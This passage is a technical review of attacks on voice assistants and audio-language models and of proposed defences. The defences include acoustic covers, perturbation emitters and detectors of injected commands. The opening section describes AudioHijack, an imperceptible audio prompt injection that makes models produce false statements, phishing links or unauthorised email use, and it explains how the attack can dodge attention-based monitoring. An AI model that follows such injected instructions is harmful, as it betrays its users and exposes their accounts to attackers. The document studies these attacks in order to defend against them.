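Like the model that PALS protects, audio-language models respond to sound without a separate recogniser, and they accept text alongside it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the FAKEBOB team) presents AudioHijack, an attack on such models. The attacker alters a recording, such as a song or a meeting, that somebody later gives to an assistant. The alteration makes the model do what the attacker wants, whatever the user asked for.

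The team tested the attack on 13 models with user requests it had not been prepared for. The attacker's goals included false statements, phishing links and unauthorised use of tools such as email, and average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 per cent depending on the goal. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with rates between 15 and 42 per cent. Recordings prepared on public models also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, although less reliably.

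AudioHijack makes its perturbation resemble the reverberation of a room. By the team's measurements, the difference between the altered recording and a naturally reverberated one was at least 28.6 dB weaker than the recording, or less than a 25th of its amplitude. They call the result imperceptible, but they compared it with a version that already has reverberation, not with the original, and they used automatic measures instead of human listeners. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the recording resembles one made in an echoing room, and a listener might well hear the echo.

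This weakens Dompteur's assumption that people will notice an attack once they can hear it. They may have no reason to suspect a slight echo, since real rooms produce echoes all the time. Dompteur's listening test would not reveal this problem, because it measured whether altered recordings sounded worse than the originals, not whether anyone would suspect an attack.

It is unknown how well Dompteur would work against AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues cite Dompteur as showing that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden by masking, but they did not test it. Dompteur's filter might delete the fainter parts of the reverberation that AudioHijack adds. An attacker could then make the reverberation stronger, which would reduce the sound quality somewhat, but the reverberation might still seem natural.

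They did test an adapted version of WaveGuard, along with four other defences:

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Shows the model examples of injected instructions | Attack success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most goals |
| Self-check | Asks the model whether its answer fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
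| Masking parts of the audio input | Checks how much the model's predictions change | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| WaveGuard, adapted | Checks how much the predictions change after a distortion | AUC below 0.6 for all four distortions |
| Inspecting attention | Checks how much weight the model gives to the recording and to the user's request | 98% of alarms correct, 93% of attacks caught |

WaveGuard did little better than guessing, but the test was not entirely fair. An audio-language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the team could not compare transcripts. They instead compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, which they considered an unstable signal. The distortions they list are rounding, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding, but not Mel inversion, which had been WaveGuard's strongest. The result shows that WaveGuard does not transfer easily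 to these models, but not that comparing transcripts would fail on an ordinary recogniser.

Inspecting attention worked best because AudioHijack has to draw the model's attention away from the user's request. When the attackers reduced this effect to avoid detection, the share of attacks caught fell from 93 to 69 per cent, while the attacks' success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Inspecting attention also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services do not usually have.

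### Why an injected command should pass both defences

AudioHijack is an in-band attack, so a defence that examines the recording at least has a perturbation to find. An ultrasonic command leaves none because, as Zhang and colleagues showed, the microphone has already turned it into speech at audible frequencies. Dompteur's designers said no defence could block a command in ordinary speech without also blocking the owner. They could accept that because people in the room would normally hear the words, but people can't hear an ultrasonic command.

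Dompteur cannot detect this, because it estimates what people can hear from the recording alone. If the owner is silent, the injected command is probably the loudest sound in the file, so nothing masks it. Suppose one of its components has a level of 60 dB at a frequency where the threshold is 20 dB. Even with Φ at 14, the filter deletes only components of up to 34 dB at that frequency, so this one remains. Limiting the audio to the band from 200 to 7,000 Hz does not remove the command either, because that band contains nearly all the frequencies a recogniser needs. Retraining does not help, since it teaches the recogniser to rely on audible speech.

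WaveGuard should fail to detect the command because its transcript is stable. The recording contains the attacker's words, so the recogniser does not depend on a fragile pattern to produce them. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding preserve the features that distinguish one speech sound from another, so both copies should give the same command and a character error rate near zero. A person speaking the same words would produce the same result.

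This is an inference from how the defences work, since both teams tested them on in-band perturbations. The inference is weakest for commands that barely reach the device. These may be faint and distorted, so Dompteur might delete enough of a word to make it unrecognisable, or WaveGuard's distortion might change the transcript and raise an alarm. As with waveform filters, the same could happen to an owner's faint speech.

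## Acting before the signal is digitised: MetaGuardian and SUAD Defense

Waveform filters, randomized smoothing, Dompteur and WaveGuard all work on a recording that already contains the injected command as speech. A defence in front of the microphone can weaken the ultrasound before the microphone converts it into speech. Two systems from 2025 act at this stage without altering the microphone. MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed cover that blocks ultrasound. SUAD Defense makes a phone play its own ultrasound, which garbles the command as the microphone demodulates it.

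### What a filter gains by coming first

The amplitude of the recovered command grows with the square of the ultrasound's amplitude. If a filter in front of the microphone passes a fraction *g* of the ultrasound, the command therefore shrinks to *g*² of its former amplitude. In decibels,

20·log₁₀(*g*²) = 2 × 20·log₁₀(*g*)

so the command loses twice as many decibels as the ultrasound. Cutting the ultrasound by 20 dB, to a tenth, cuts the command by 40 dB, to a hundredth. The owner's voice contains no ultrasound that matters to the recogniser, so it stays as loud as before.

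The same low-pass filter has very different effects elsewhere in the front end:

| Position of the filter | Effect on the ultrasonic carrier | Effect on the command |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the microphone | 20 dB weaker | 40 dB weaker |
| Between microphone and amplifier | 20 dB weaker | Amplifier's contribution 40 dB weaker, microphone's contribution unchanged |
| After the amplifier | 20 dB weaker | None |

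A filter between the two parts gives only partial protection because, as Zhang and colleagues found, the microphone demodulates some of the signal itself.

An attacker can respond with stronger ultrasound, but offsetting a 20 dB loss takes ten times the pressure, or a hundred times the power. The audible leak from the attacker's loudspeaker would then become 40 dB louder, so people nearby might well hear the attack.

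The filter has to cover a wide band. Squaring recreates each speech frequency by multiplying the carrier by a neighbouring ultrasonic tone, so a narrow filter that weakens the carrier alone by 20 dB weakens the command by only 20 dB. An attacker can also move the carrier to a frequency the filter misses.

### Redesigning the microphone

Such a filter would be most convenient inside the microphone's package. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2017 that most MEMS microphones in mobile devices let through sound above 20 kHz, and proposed microphones that suppress it. They did not build a prototype, and their only example was the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted ultrasonic attacks.

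Giechaskiel and Rasmussen go further and write that this phone was designed to suppress ultrasound, but the words they quote are Zhang and colleagues' description of what a better microphone should do. Xia and colleagues' later measurements suggested that the phone's resistance came from a low-gain amplifier, and the phone still obeyed ultrasonic commands sent through a table. Its resistance is therefore poor evidence that anyone has built the kind of microphone Zhang and colleagues proposed.

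Engineers who protect circuits from radio interference have more experience with early filtering. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that these engineers recommend filtering a signal before it reaches a nonlinear component. This has reduced unwanted voltage shifts by a factor of up to 12.5, but the filter may need bulky parts and may add noise.

Making the hardware more linear also weakens the command, but less effectively than reducing the ultrasound. Halving the gain of the squared term halves the command's amplitude (a 6 dB reduction), while halving the ultrasound's amplitude reduces the command's to a quarter (12 dB).

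None of this helps people who already own a device. *MetaGuardian* points out that manufacturers usually build microphones into closed chips, whose circuits can't be accessed to change them. Circuits also differ from device to device, so a modification for one would not suit another. An external electronic filter would need its own sound sensor and power supply.

### A cover made of small resonators

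MetaGuardian needs no power and sits outside the device. It uses an acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose shape controls how sound of different frequencies passes through it. The part that blocks ultrasound contains small cylindrical cavities with narrow necks. Each cavity absorbs sound most strongly near its resonant frequency,

*f*₀ = *v*/(4(*h* + *r*))

where *v* is the speed of sound in air, *h* the depth of the cavity and *r* the radius of the neck. At this frequency, the cavity and neck together are about a quarter of a wavelength deep. A wave that enters and reflects off the bottom comes back half a cycle late, so it opposes the incoming sound.

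The design has three cavities, 2, 3.2 and 4.8 mm deep. With very narrow necks, they would resonate near 43, 27 and 18 kHz, and wider necks lower these frequencies. A single cavity normally blocks a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, and the team estimate that covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 such cavities. They instead placed the three in a line, 0.1 mm apart, so that the air in each affects its neighbour. In their simulations, this made each cavity's band nearly four times as wide, and less than 15 per cent of the ultrasound got through.

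The team do not say whether the 15 per cent refers to pressure or energy, and the difference is large after squaring. If it refers to pressure, the command falls to about 2 per cent of its amplitude, a reduction of 33 dB. If it refers to energy, the pressure falls to 39 per cent and the command to 15 per cent of its amplitude, a reduction of 16 dB.

The account of the physical measurements is also unclear. It describes MetaGuardian as effective across the whole range, but gives a range of only 16 to 28 kHz for the arrangement MetaGuardian uses, a straight row with 0.1 mm spacing. The test pieces may be mislabelled.

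A second part of the cover counters in-band perturbations by amplifying sound instead of blocking it. Its 28.5 mm channel, folded into a block 15 mm long, resonates near 3 kHz. According to the team, perturbations often lie between 2 and 4 kHz, a range that carries only about a tenth of the information in speech. In simulations of the complete phone cover, the channel amplified sound near 2.8 kHz by up to 78.8 times. The team expect this to distort the perturbation so much that it no longer works.

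The explanation is incomplete, because a resonator amplifies speech and perturbation equally at each frequency, leaving their ratio unchanged. The distortion would have to come from overloading the microphone, which could also affect the owner's voice.

### How well the cover worked

The team tested five phones and four smart speakers, including the iPhone 16 Pro, Pixel 8 Pro and fifth-generation Echo Dot. They made 30 attempts with each attack:

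| Type of attack | Test | Result with the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound and near-ultrasound | DolphinAttack, LipRead and NUIT on nine devices | All blocked at long range (3.8 to 19.8 m), over 93% blocked at 50 cm |
| In-band perturbation | Five published attacks on five devices | All blocked at 0.3 to 2 m, over 97% blocked at 10 cm |
| Laser light | 60 mW pointer aimed at the cover from five angles | A sensor detected no light passing through |

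The long-range results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team reports no attempts on the same devices without the cover. It took the distances and expected attack success rates from earlier papers. LipRead needed 61 loudspeakers to reach 7.6 metres, whereas this team used a 3-watt ultrasonic speaker, so an attack from that distance might have failed without any defence.

The results at 50 cm are more informative, although some unprotected phones in the 2017 tests rejected ultrasonic commands from that distance. The team attribute the slightly lower protection to the stronger signal at close range, some of which gets past the cover. This fits the arithmetic, since a cover that passes 15 per cent of the pressure would reduce a maximum attack distance of 175 cm to about 26 cm.

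The MetaGuardian team considers close-range attacks impractical because speaker arrays and amplifiers are hard to hide. This reasoning does not apply to NUIT, which uses ordinary loudspeakers and can use a phone's own speaker to attack it, or to ultrasound sent through a table, which the team did not test. Cotton and tape over the microphone did not stop commands sent this way in Yan and colleagues' tests, so a cover probably would not either.

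The cover still blocked more than 93 per cent of ultrasonic attacks from 50 cm away when the attacker was 15 to 60 degrees from straight ahead. When volunteers carried the phones while moving at 2 metres a second, at least 97 per cent of the words in the attacks became unrecognisable, though movement probably makes an attack harder even without a cover.

The laser test measured only light. A microphone's response is proportional to the light's power rather than its square, so blocking half the light only halves the signal. The most sensitive speaker in *Light Commands* needed 0.5 mW, so a barrier that let through 0.8 per cent of a 60 mW beam could fail if that light reached the microphone. The sensor's reading is encouraging, but using the laser to send a spoken command to a covered device would be a better test.

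### What the cover costs its user

The team tested whether the cover lets genuine commands through, using synthetic speech and 20 volunteers, half of them women. The covered devices recognised every command, and other devices recognised every command that the covered ones played back. The commands were short and familiar, such as a question about the weather, so the results are weak evidence that the cover would work with dictation or a quiet voice across a noisy room. The team did not report whether phone calls and video recordings sounded normal. They might not, because the cover weakens sound above 16 kHz and strongly amplifies part of the speech range.

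The three cavities take up less than 1 cubic centimetre, but the cover around them is much larger. The phone version measures 40 × 25 × 15 mm and clips over the microphone at the bottom of the phone. The speaker version measures 25 × 20 × 10 mm and covers one microphone, so a smart speaker needs several. The cover also has to leave buttons free. The team call the design portable but acknowledge that such covers are often bulky, heavy and unattractive.

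They also note that the cover does nothing against radio waves picked up by the wiring, and that its fixed frequency range leaves it open to attackers who change their signal to avoid it. They did not test such an attacker. The risk is real, because the *BackDoor* experiments produced an audible tone in ordinary devices from ultrasound at 45 and 50 kHz, above the cover's intended range. The printing files are also public, so an attacker could print a copy and measure what it lets through.

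### Cancelling a command instead of blocking it

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a circuit that would let the ultrasound in but cancel the command it creates. Placed before the front end's low-pass filter, the circuit would detect amplitude-modulated ultrasound, extract a copy of the command from it, scale the copy and subtract it from the signal. Ordinary speech should be unaffected because it does not match anything in the ultrasound. They reported no test of this circuit either.

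Cancellation has to be precise. If the copy is 10 per cent too weak, a tenth of the command remains, a reduction of only 20 dB. To match the 40 dB reduction that an acoustic filter achieves with a 20 dB cut, the copy's amplitude would have to be right to within 1 per cent and, at 1 kHz, its timing to within about 1.6 microseconds. The circuit would also have to reproduce the microphone's squaring, or the distorted by-product of the command would remain.

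Another difficulty is that the low-pass filter in existing devices removes the ultrasound before software can examine it. *Inaudible Voice Attack Cancellation* (Qian, 2018), a student report, describes a way around this. A transmitter plays two extra ultrasonic tones, at 23 and 43 kHz, and the microphone's nonlinearity mixes them with the attack. If the attack's carrier is at 30 kHz, the mixing creates tones at 7 and 13 kHz, the differences between the carrier and the two extra tones. Both pass the low-pass filter, with a copy of the command around each.

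The two differences add up to 20 kHz for any carrier between 23 and 43 kHz, so after the scheme's first stage in the air, software looks for two peaks with that sum and uses one of the copies to subtract the command from the speech.

Qian intended it to cover carriers from 20 kHz, but the sum does not work below 23 kHz. At 21 kHz, for example, the differences are 2 and 22 kHz. The extra tones can also worsen the attack before the subtraction, since a carrier at 25 kHz would put a second copy of the command around 2 kHz, in the middle of the speech range. The scheme removed the attack in a computer simulation, but the circuits for a physical test were unfinished.

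Qian then co-wrote *Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems* with He, Bian and colleagues (2019), on active cancellation. (This is not the team that tested filters for image classifiers.) According to the *MetaGuardian* team, the system uses an array of extra loudspeakers, stops more than 90 per cent of attacks and leaves the voice assistant working normally, but the array needs power and is too cumbersome for a phone.

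### How SUAD Defense spoils a command

The defence in *SUAD* needs no extra equipment because it uses the phone's own loudspeaker, which continuously repeats a short perturbation on an 18 kHz carrier. Without an attack, the recogniser ignores this high-frequency background noise. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone's nonlinearity mixes the two signals and adds a version of the perturbation to the command.

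The defence uses the mathematics of in-band attacks to disrupt the attacker's commands. The team searched for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single perturbation that would make a recogniser misread many different commands. During the search, they simulated the microphone's nonlinearity and varied the attack's carrier and timing, since a defender cannot know either in advance. They aimed for a perturbation that stayed below a set strength and made the recogniser get more than 70 per cent of the characters wrong.

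In tests from 50 cm, the defence blocked more than 98 per cent of attempts to wake an assistant with each of three attacks: DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and the team's own attack through a table. Without the defence, the two table attacks always succeeded from that distance, so this evidence is stronger than the long-range results for MetaGuardian. Changing the attack's timing relative to the perturbation made little difference.

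A defence's small failure rate still matters if an attacker can keep trying, and the owner would not hear the failed attempts. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts.

The team tested the effect on genuine commands by playing 100 spoken wake phrases while both an attack and the defence were running, and reported no interference. They did not describe a similar test with longer commands. Their claim that the blocked attacks indicate few false positives is mistaken, because only tests with genuine speech can show how often a defence interferes with the owner's commands.

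### Does the perturbation always reach the command?

The square law suggests a limit to the method. Write the attack as (1 + *x*)·cos(2π*f*_c *t*), where *x* is the command, and the defence as δ·cos(2π*f*_x *t*), where δ is the perturbation. Squaring their sum produces the term

(1 + *x*)·δ·cos(2π(*f*_c − *f*_x)*t*)

The perturbation therefore ends up around the difference between the two carrier frequencies. For an attack at 21 kHz, this is around 3 kHz, where the perturbation can disrupt speech. For an attack at 40 kHz, it is around 22 kHz, where the low-pass filter removes most of the perturbation.

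Squaring also produces a distorted version of the perturbation, δ²/2, at speech frequencies, whether or not there is an attack. If this term were strong enough to ruin an injected command, it could also ruin a genuine one of similar loudness.

*SUAD Defense* nevertheless reports a success rate above 98 per cent at every carrier frequency tested, with slightly better protection at higher frequencies. The simple formula does not predict this. Either the carriers tested were fairly close to 18 kHz, or some other effect in the phone contributed. A test at 40 kHz, the carrier *MetaGuardian* used for its version of LipRead, would help decide between these explanations.

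The team did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could record the perturbation, because the phone broadcasts it constantly, and then look for a command that survives it. Randomising the carrier and timing during training prepares the defence for unfamiliar attacks, but not for one designed to defeat it. The perturbation would probably not affect a laser attack, which has no ultrasonic carrier for it to mix with.

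### The cost of constant emission

The SUAD team say that the defence needs little power because the loudspeaker is close to the microphone, but they give no measurement. If it used 100 mW, it would consume 2.4 watt-hours in a full day, about a sixth of the energy in a 15 watt-hour phone battery. At 10 mW, it would consume less than 2 per cent. The actual power use depends on the phone and on how loud the perturbation has to be.

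Children, dogs and cats can hear tones at 18 kHz, so a phone that plays one all day might annoy them even if its adult owner hears nothing. Some phones may also be unable to play the tone loudly enough for the defence to work. One example could be the LG phone whose loudspeaker was too weak above 16 kHz to carry out NUIT.

### Why manufacturers have not obviously adopted these ideas

There seems to be no public evidence that a microphone maker has adopted a filter, canceller or perturbation designed to stop ultrasonic commands. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen concluded in 2020 that the effectiveness of most proposed countermeasures was still theoretical, and that researchers had discussed their costs only superficially. Makers could have improved their microphones without announcing it, since datasheets generally omit a microphone's response to out-of-band signals.

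Tests on newer phones suggest that any such improvements are not universal. The SUAD team's attack worked on a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, both released in 2024. Their microphones evidently still demodulated a command, although the attack sent ultrasound through a table and so does not show how these phones respond to ultrasound in air.

Manufacturers also have reasons to let high frequencies in. Some devices use ultrasound to detect a nearby person or recognise gestures, and *MetaGuardian* acknowledges that its cover may interfere with these functions. Unlike someone who adds a cover later, a manufacturer could design the filter and the sensing system together, for example by giving the sensing system a separate microphone that the speech recogniser never uses.

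Software access is another obstacle. *MetaGuardian* reports that smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei do not give outside developers access to their audio, so only the manufacturer could install a detector or complete Qian's subtraction. A passive cover avoids this problem. SUAD Defense partly avoids it, because playing a perturbation does not need access to the microphone, but it was tested only on phones.

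A filter that blocked only frequencies above 20 kHz would be an easier compromise for a manufacturer, because it would preserve the full audible range and any sensing between 18 and 20 kHz. But it would leave the device open to NUIT, which works below 20 kHz.

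## Detecting an injected signal: EarArray and MicGuard

Most devices in use probably have nothing to keep ultrasound from reaching the microphone, so researchers have also tried to detect injected commands in the recording. The evidence has to come from the sound, because an injected command can contain the same words as a spoken one. The microphone may have distorted the command, leaving, for example, the low-frequency trace that LipRead measures. One microphone may also have recorded the command much more strongly than another, or part of the carrier may remain. A device that detects an injected command can ignore it or ask the owner to confirm it, but a detector cannot remove the command.

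### The DolphinAttack classifier

Zhang and colleagues compared a synthetic voice with two recordings of it, one played aloud and one sent on ultrasound. The ultrasonic version differed visibly from the other two between 500 and 1,000 Hz. To test whether software could detect such differences, they computed 15 features of each recording's waveform and frequencies and gave them to a support vector machine, which treats each recording as a point and looks for the boundary that separates two groups of points by the widest gap.

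They recorded 12 synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", each once as audible sound and once as ultrasound. They trained the classifier on 10 of the 24 recordings and tested it on the other 14. It correctly labelled all seven attacks and all seven audible recordings.

With so few tests, the true rate of missed attacks or false alarms could still be as high as about 35 per cent. The training set is even weaker evidence, because a flat boundary can almost always separate ten points in 15 dimensions, whatever their labels. All the recordings contained the same phrase, and none contained a human voice.

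Distortion also varies from one microphone to another. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) report in *EarArray* that the skew that LipRead measures was a valid sign of attack on a Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or iPhone SE. Their detector instead relies on how sound travels around the device.

### Ultrasound casts a shadow

Sound bends easily around objects smaller than its wavelength. At 500 Hz, the wavelength in air is about 69 cm, so speech bends around a smart speaker 10 cm wide and reaches all its microphones at similar strength. At 25 kHz, the wavelength is only 1.4 cm. The device blocks much of this sound, so the microphones on the far side receive a weaker signal.

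Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than speech, an effect EarArray emphasises. But at these frequencies the loss is roughly 1 dB per metre, or about 0.1 dB across the device, so the shadow must account for most of the difference, which the microphone's squaring then magnifies.

The team tested this with a 500 Hz tone, played both as audible sound and on an ultrasound carrier, from different directions. They measured how much the recorded strength varied across five microphones. At 30 cm, this variation was 0.17 to 0.5 for audible sound and 0.65 to 1 for ultrasound. At longer distances, the ranges were 0.15 to 0.62 and 0.57 to 1. These overlap slightly, so a single cut-off would have misclassified some signals.

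EarArray discards pauses, cuts the speech into 0.4-second windows and calculates the power at each microphone between 50 Hz and 2 kHz. It then computes the difference in power between the strongest and weakest microphones, the standard deviation of power across all the microphones, and the correlation between the spectra of the two that differ most. A support vector machine trained on both attacks and audible commands uses these three measurements to classify the speech as one or the other.

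All three measurements use the command at speech frequencies. EarArray therefore still works if the front end removes the ultrasonic carrier.

### How accurate EarArray is

The main prototype was a cylinder about the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side. The test commands came from 25 volunteers and a speech synthesiser. EarArray classified about 99 per cent of the recordings correctly, and its accuracy changed little between 30 cm and 3 metres. A phone-sized prototype with three microphones kept its accuracy above 96.8 per cent, although it did slightly worse from some directions.

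The team recorded the volunteers on phones, then played the recordings through a small loudspeaker as the audible commands. This kept the words the same in both groups, but a person's head and body radiate sound differently from a loudspeaker. A test with people talking directly to the prototype would give a better estimate of false alarms.

EarArray can also indicate roughly where an attack comes from. Smart speakers usually locate a voice by comparing its arrival times at different microphones, but in an ultrasonic attack the shadowed microphones may record too little for that. EarArray instead uses the microphone with the strongest signal to choose one of four directions. Its accuracy was 100 per cent for three directions and 97.89 per cent for the fourth, and the paper gives the lower figure as its summary result. Each direction covers a quarter of a circle, so the result can suggest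 a particular window or wall but is too coarse to find a hidden transmitter.

An attacker could try to evade the detector by filling in the shadow with a second loudspeaker. The team tested this by placing two ultrasonic loudspeakers on opposite sides of the prototype, each 60 cm away and playing the same command. EarArray then caught only 85.7 per cent of attacks. The LipRead team had abandoned a similar comparison between microphones because of this weakness. Nobody has reported a test with three or four loudspeakers, which might even out the levels further. Walls and obstacles had little effect on detection.

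### Why one microphone is not enough

A device with one microphone cannot use EarArray, because a single level does not show whether there is a shadow. A weak recording might come from a quiet voice, a distant one or faint ultrasound. EarArray says a device needs at least three microphones.

Microphone position matters too. The iPhone XR has four microphones on different sides, but all five smart speakers in the EarArray team's survey have theirs on the flat top. Ultrasound from the side could reach all of those microphones without the speaker's body blocking it. The prototype avoided this problem because its microphones were around its side, and the team did not test a flat arrangement. EarArray may therefore need new smart speaker designs, although the team describes it as requiring no hardware modification.

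Ordinary apps cannot record each microphone separately, so the team built prototypes instead of using commercial devices. A manufacturer can record them separately, but if its software merges the recordings into one cleaner signal before the detector runs, the differences in level are lost.

### Learning only what normal speech looks like

A classifier trained on attacks may fail when the attacker uses a different loudspeaker or targets a different phone. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with NormDetect, which is trained only on normal recordings. It compresses a recording's spectrum into a short numerical description, replaces this with the closest matches from a stored set of normal descriptions, and rebuilds the spectrum from them. The rebuilt spectrum is fairly close to the original for normal speech but not for an attack, so NormDetect raises an alarm when the difference is large.

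They report an equal error rate of 2.23 per cent, and an AUC of 99.48 per cent (100 per cent would be perfect) on 383,320 recordings.

*MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to lasers and radio waves. (This is not the IBM team behind the patent on frequency bands.) MicGuard needs only one microphone and was trained on 2,438 recordings from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection, none of them from the devices it was to protect. The paper's comparison of defences lists NormDetect as needing recordings from the protected device, but Li and colleagues say their model does not depend on samples from specific devices.

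### MicGuard's two checks

MicGuard first looks for a steady tone left by the carrier. Low-pass filters weaken high frequencies gradually, so some of a strong carrier can reach the converter, where aliasing moves it to a lower frequency. At 48,000 samples a second, a 32 kHz carrier appears at |32 − 48| = 16 kHz. On a spectrogram, it forms a horizontal line through the whole recording. MicGuard checks each frequency for such a line and rejects the recording if it finds a close match. The check would also reject a recording of an ordinary steady tone, so the MicGuard paper suggests letting users switch it off.

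The check can detect a laser that flashes at a fixed rate, which leaves a line, but not one whose brightness follows the speech. It also misses radio attacks, which leave no line because their carrier never becomes sound in the recording.

The second check measures what the team call spectral chaos. They argue that a microphone's circuits distort signals they were not designed for, adding harmonics and other by-products that spread energy across the spectrum. MicGuard divides the spectrogram into small patches and calculates the entropy of each. In its usual form, this is

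H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the patch's energy in cell *i*. If one of four cells holds all the energy, H is 0. If all four hold equal shares, H is 2. In an early test with a related measure, ordinary recordings averaged 0.08, while the averages for the three kinds of attack lay between 0.36 and 0.61.

A neural network developed for recognising images turns the resulting map into a list of features *t*. Further training draws the features of normal speech close together. MicGuard then computes how far a new recording lies from them:

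D = √((t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ))

Here μ is the average for normal speech, and the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With only one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If normal recordings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a recording that scores 16 has a D of 3. MicGuard raises an alarm when D exceeds a set limit.

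Most of the accuracy comes from the entropy map. When the same detector used the ordinary strength of each frequency instead, it accepted 23 per cent of attacks and rejected 32 per cent of genuine recordings.

### How well MicGuard worked

The test covered 16 devices: six phones, two tablets, four recorders and four bare microphone sensors. The team collected 333,655 attack recordings and 31,844 genuine ones, the latter from 20 people. For every device, attack type and power level, the AUC was above 97 per cent. Overall, MicGuard accepted 0.60 per cent of attacks and rejected 0.90 per cent of genuine recordings. (Liu and colleagues call the first number a false positive rate, a term that usually means false alarms.)

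These results cover an unusually wide range of hardware, but only short distances. The standard attack came from 15 cm away. Further tests covered distances up to 60 cm for ultrasound and lasers and 12 cm for radio waves, whereas *Light Commands* reached 110 metres.

It is also unclear how the carrier check worked on the test files. They had 16,000 samples a second, so they could not contain the 16 kHz lines shown in the team's illustrations. Yet the check reduced average processing time from 91 to 55 milliseconds, so it must have rejected many recordings early. Either aliasing had put other lines below 8 kHz or the check used earlier versions of the files. Removing the carrier check lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the entropy check alone is nearly as accurate as the two together.

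Background noise also spreads energy across the spectrum, and the disorder cannot be traced to its source from entropy alone. Noise made MicGuard reject more genuine speech. The average AUC fell from 98.8 per cent in a quiet office to 95.9 per cent with other speech playing at 70 dB.

An attacker might exploit this by sending a cleaner signal. Laser light may add little distortion, and the SUAD attack corrects in advance for distortion from the table. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows how MicGuard works would fail because the hardware inevitably leaves disorder in the recording, but they do not test such an attack.

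That argument is inconclusive because the attacker only needs to reduce the disorder to a level found in some genuine recordings. WaveGuard's simpler filters also detected nearly all ordinary attacks, but failed when the attacker accounted for them. MicGuard needs a similar test, with each attack played through real hardware.

### When the front end removes the evidence

The detector that Xia and colleagues built for NUIT compares the speech with the near-ultrasound left in the recording, so it works only if the front end preserves those frequencies. In 2026, Ling and colleagues examined near-ultrasound recordings from three newer devices. A Redmi Note 12 phone kept the high-frequency energy, but an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision microphone removed it, leaving the detector nothing to compare with the speech.

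Such filtering makes the recording cleaner, but it leaves the command in place and removes the evidence of how it arrived.

Three devices are too few to show how common this is. Ling and colleagues attribute the loss of the carrier to filters in the front end, but they show finished recordings, so later software may have contributed. If software removes the carrier, a manufacturer can run the detector before that step, but if an analogue filter removes it, only a hardware change will help.

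The detectors differ in how much they depend on the carrier:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Needs attack samples for training? | Processing that could remove the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack classifier | Distortion of the speech | Yes | Filtering that changes the distorted frequencies |
| EarArray | Differences in level between microphones | Yes | Merging the microphones into one signal |
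| Xia and colleagues' detector | Energy above 16 kHz that matches the speech | No | Low-pass filtering or downsampling |
| NormDetect | Departure from normal spectra | No | Processing that makes attacks look more normal |
| MicGuard, carrier check | A steady tone | No | Low-pass filtering or downsampling |
| MicGuard, entropy check | Disorder in the spectrum | No | Possibly noise reduction |

Nobody has measured the effects in the last column, except for the filtering that Ling and colleagues observed. The rest are inferences from how the detectors work. The effect of noise reduction is the hardest to predict, because it could remove the disorder that reveals an attack but could also leave traces that make genuine speech seem abnormal.

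### False alarms and missing field data

At MicGuard's measured false-alarm rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have a genuine one rejected about every five or six days. At the equal error rate that Li and colleagues report for NormDetect, this would happen about every two days. Adjusting either detector's threshold to reduce false alarms would make it miss more attacks.

As with LipRead, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare. If one command in 10,000 is an attack, a million commands would include 100 attacks, and MicGuard would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 9,000 genuine commands, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real. Users may then learn to dismiss every alarm.

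Error rates can also change sharply with new recordings. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for speech replayed through a loudspeaker. Its equal error rate was 0.3 per cent on its developers' own 255,173 recordings but 11.6 per cent on a public collection of 18,030. Detecting replayed speech is a different problem from detecting injected commands, but the increase is a reason not to assume that laboratory results will hold in people's homes.

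EarArray and MicGuard have no published results from everyday use. The EarArray team analysed their recordings afterwards on a computer. Liu and colleagues ran MicGuard on a phone to measure its speed, and it took an average of 231 milliseconds per recording. A useful field trial would count false alarms over several months in homes with children, televisions and people speaking different languages. It would have to use the audio that each device's recogniser receives, since the device may already have filtered it, combined the signals from its microphones or reduced the noise.
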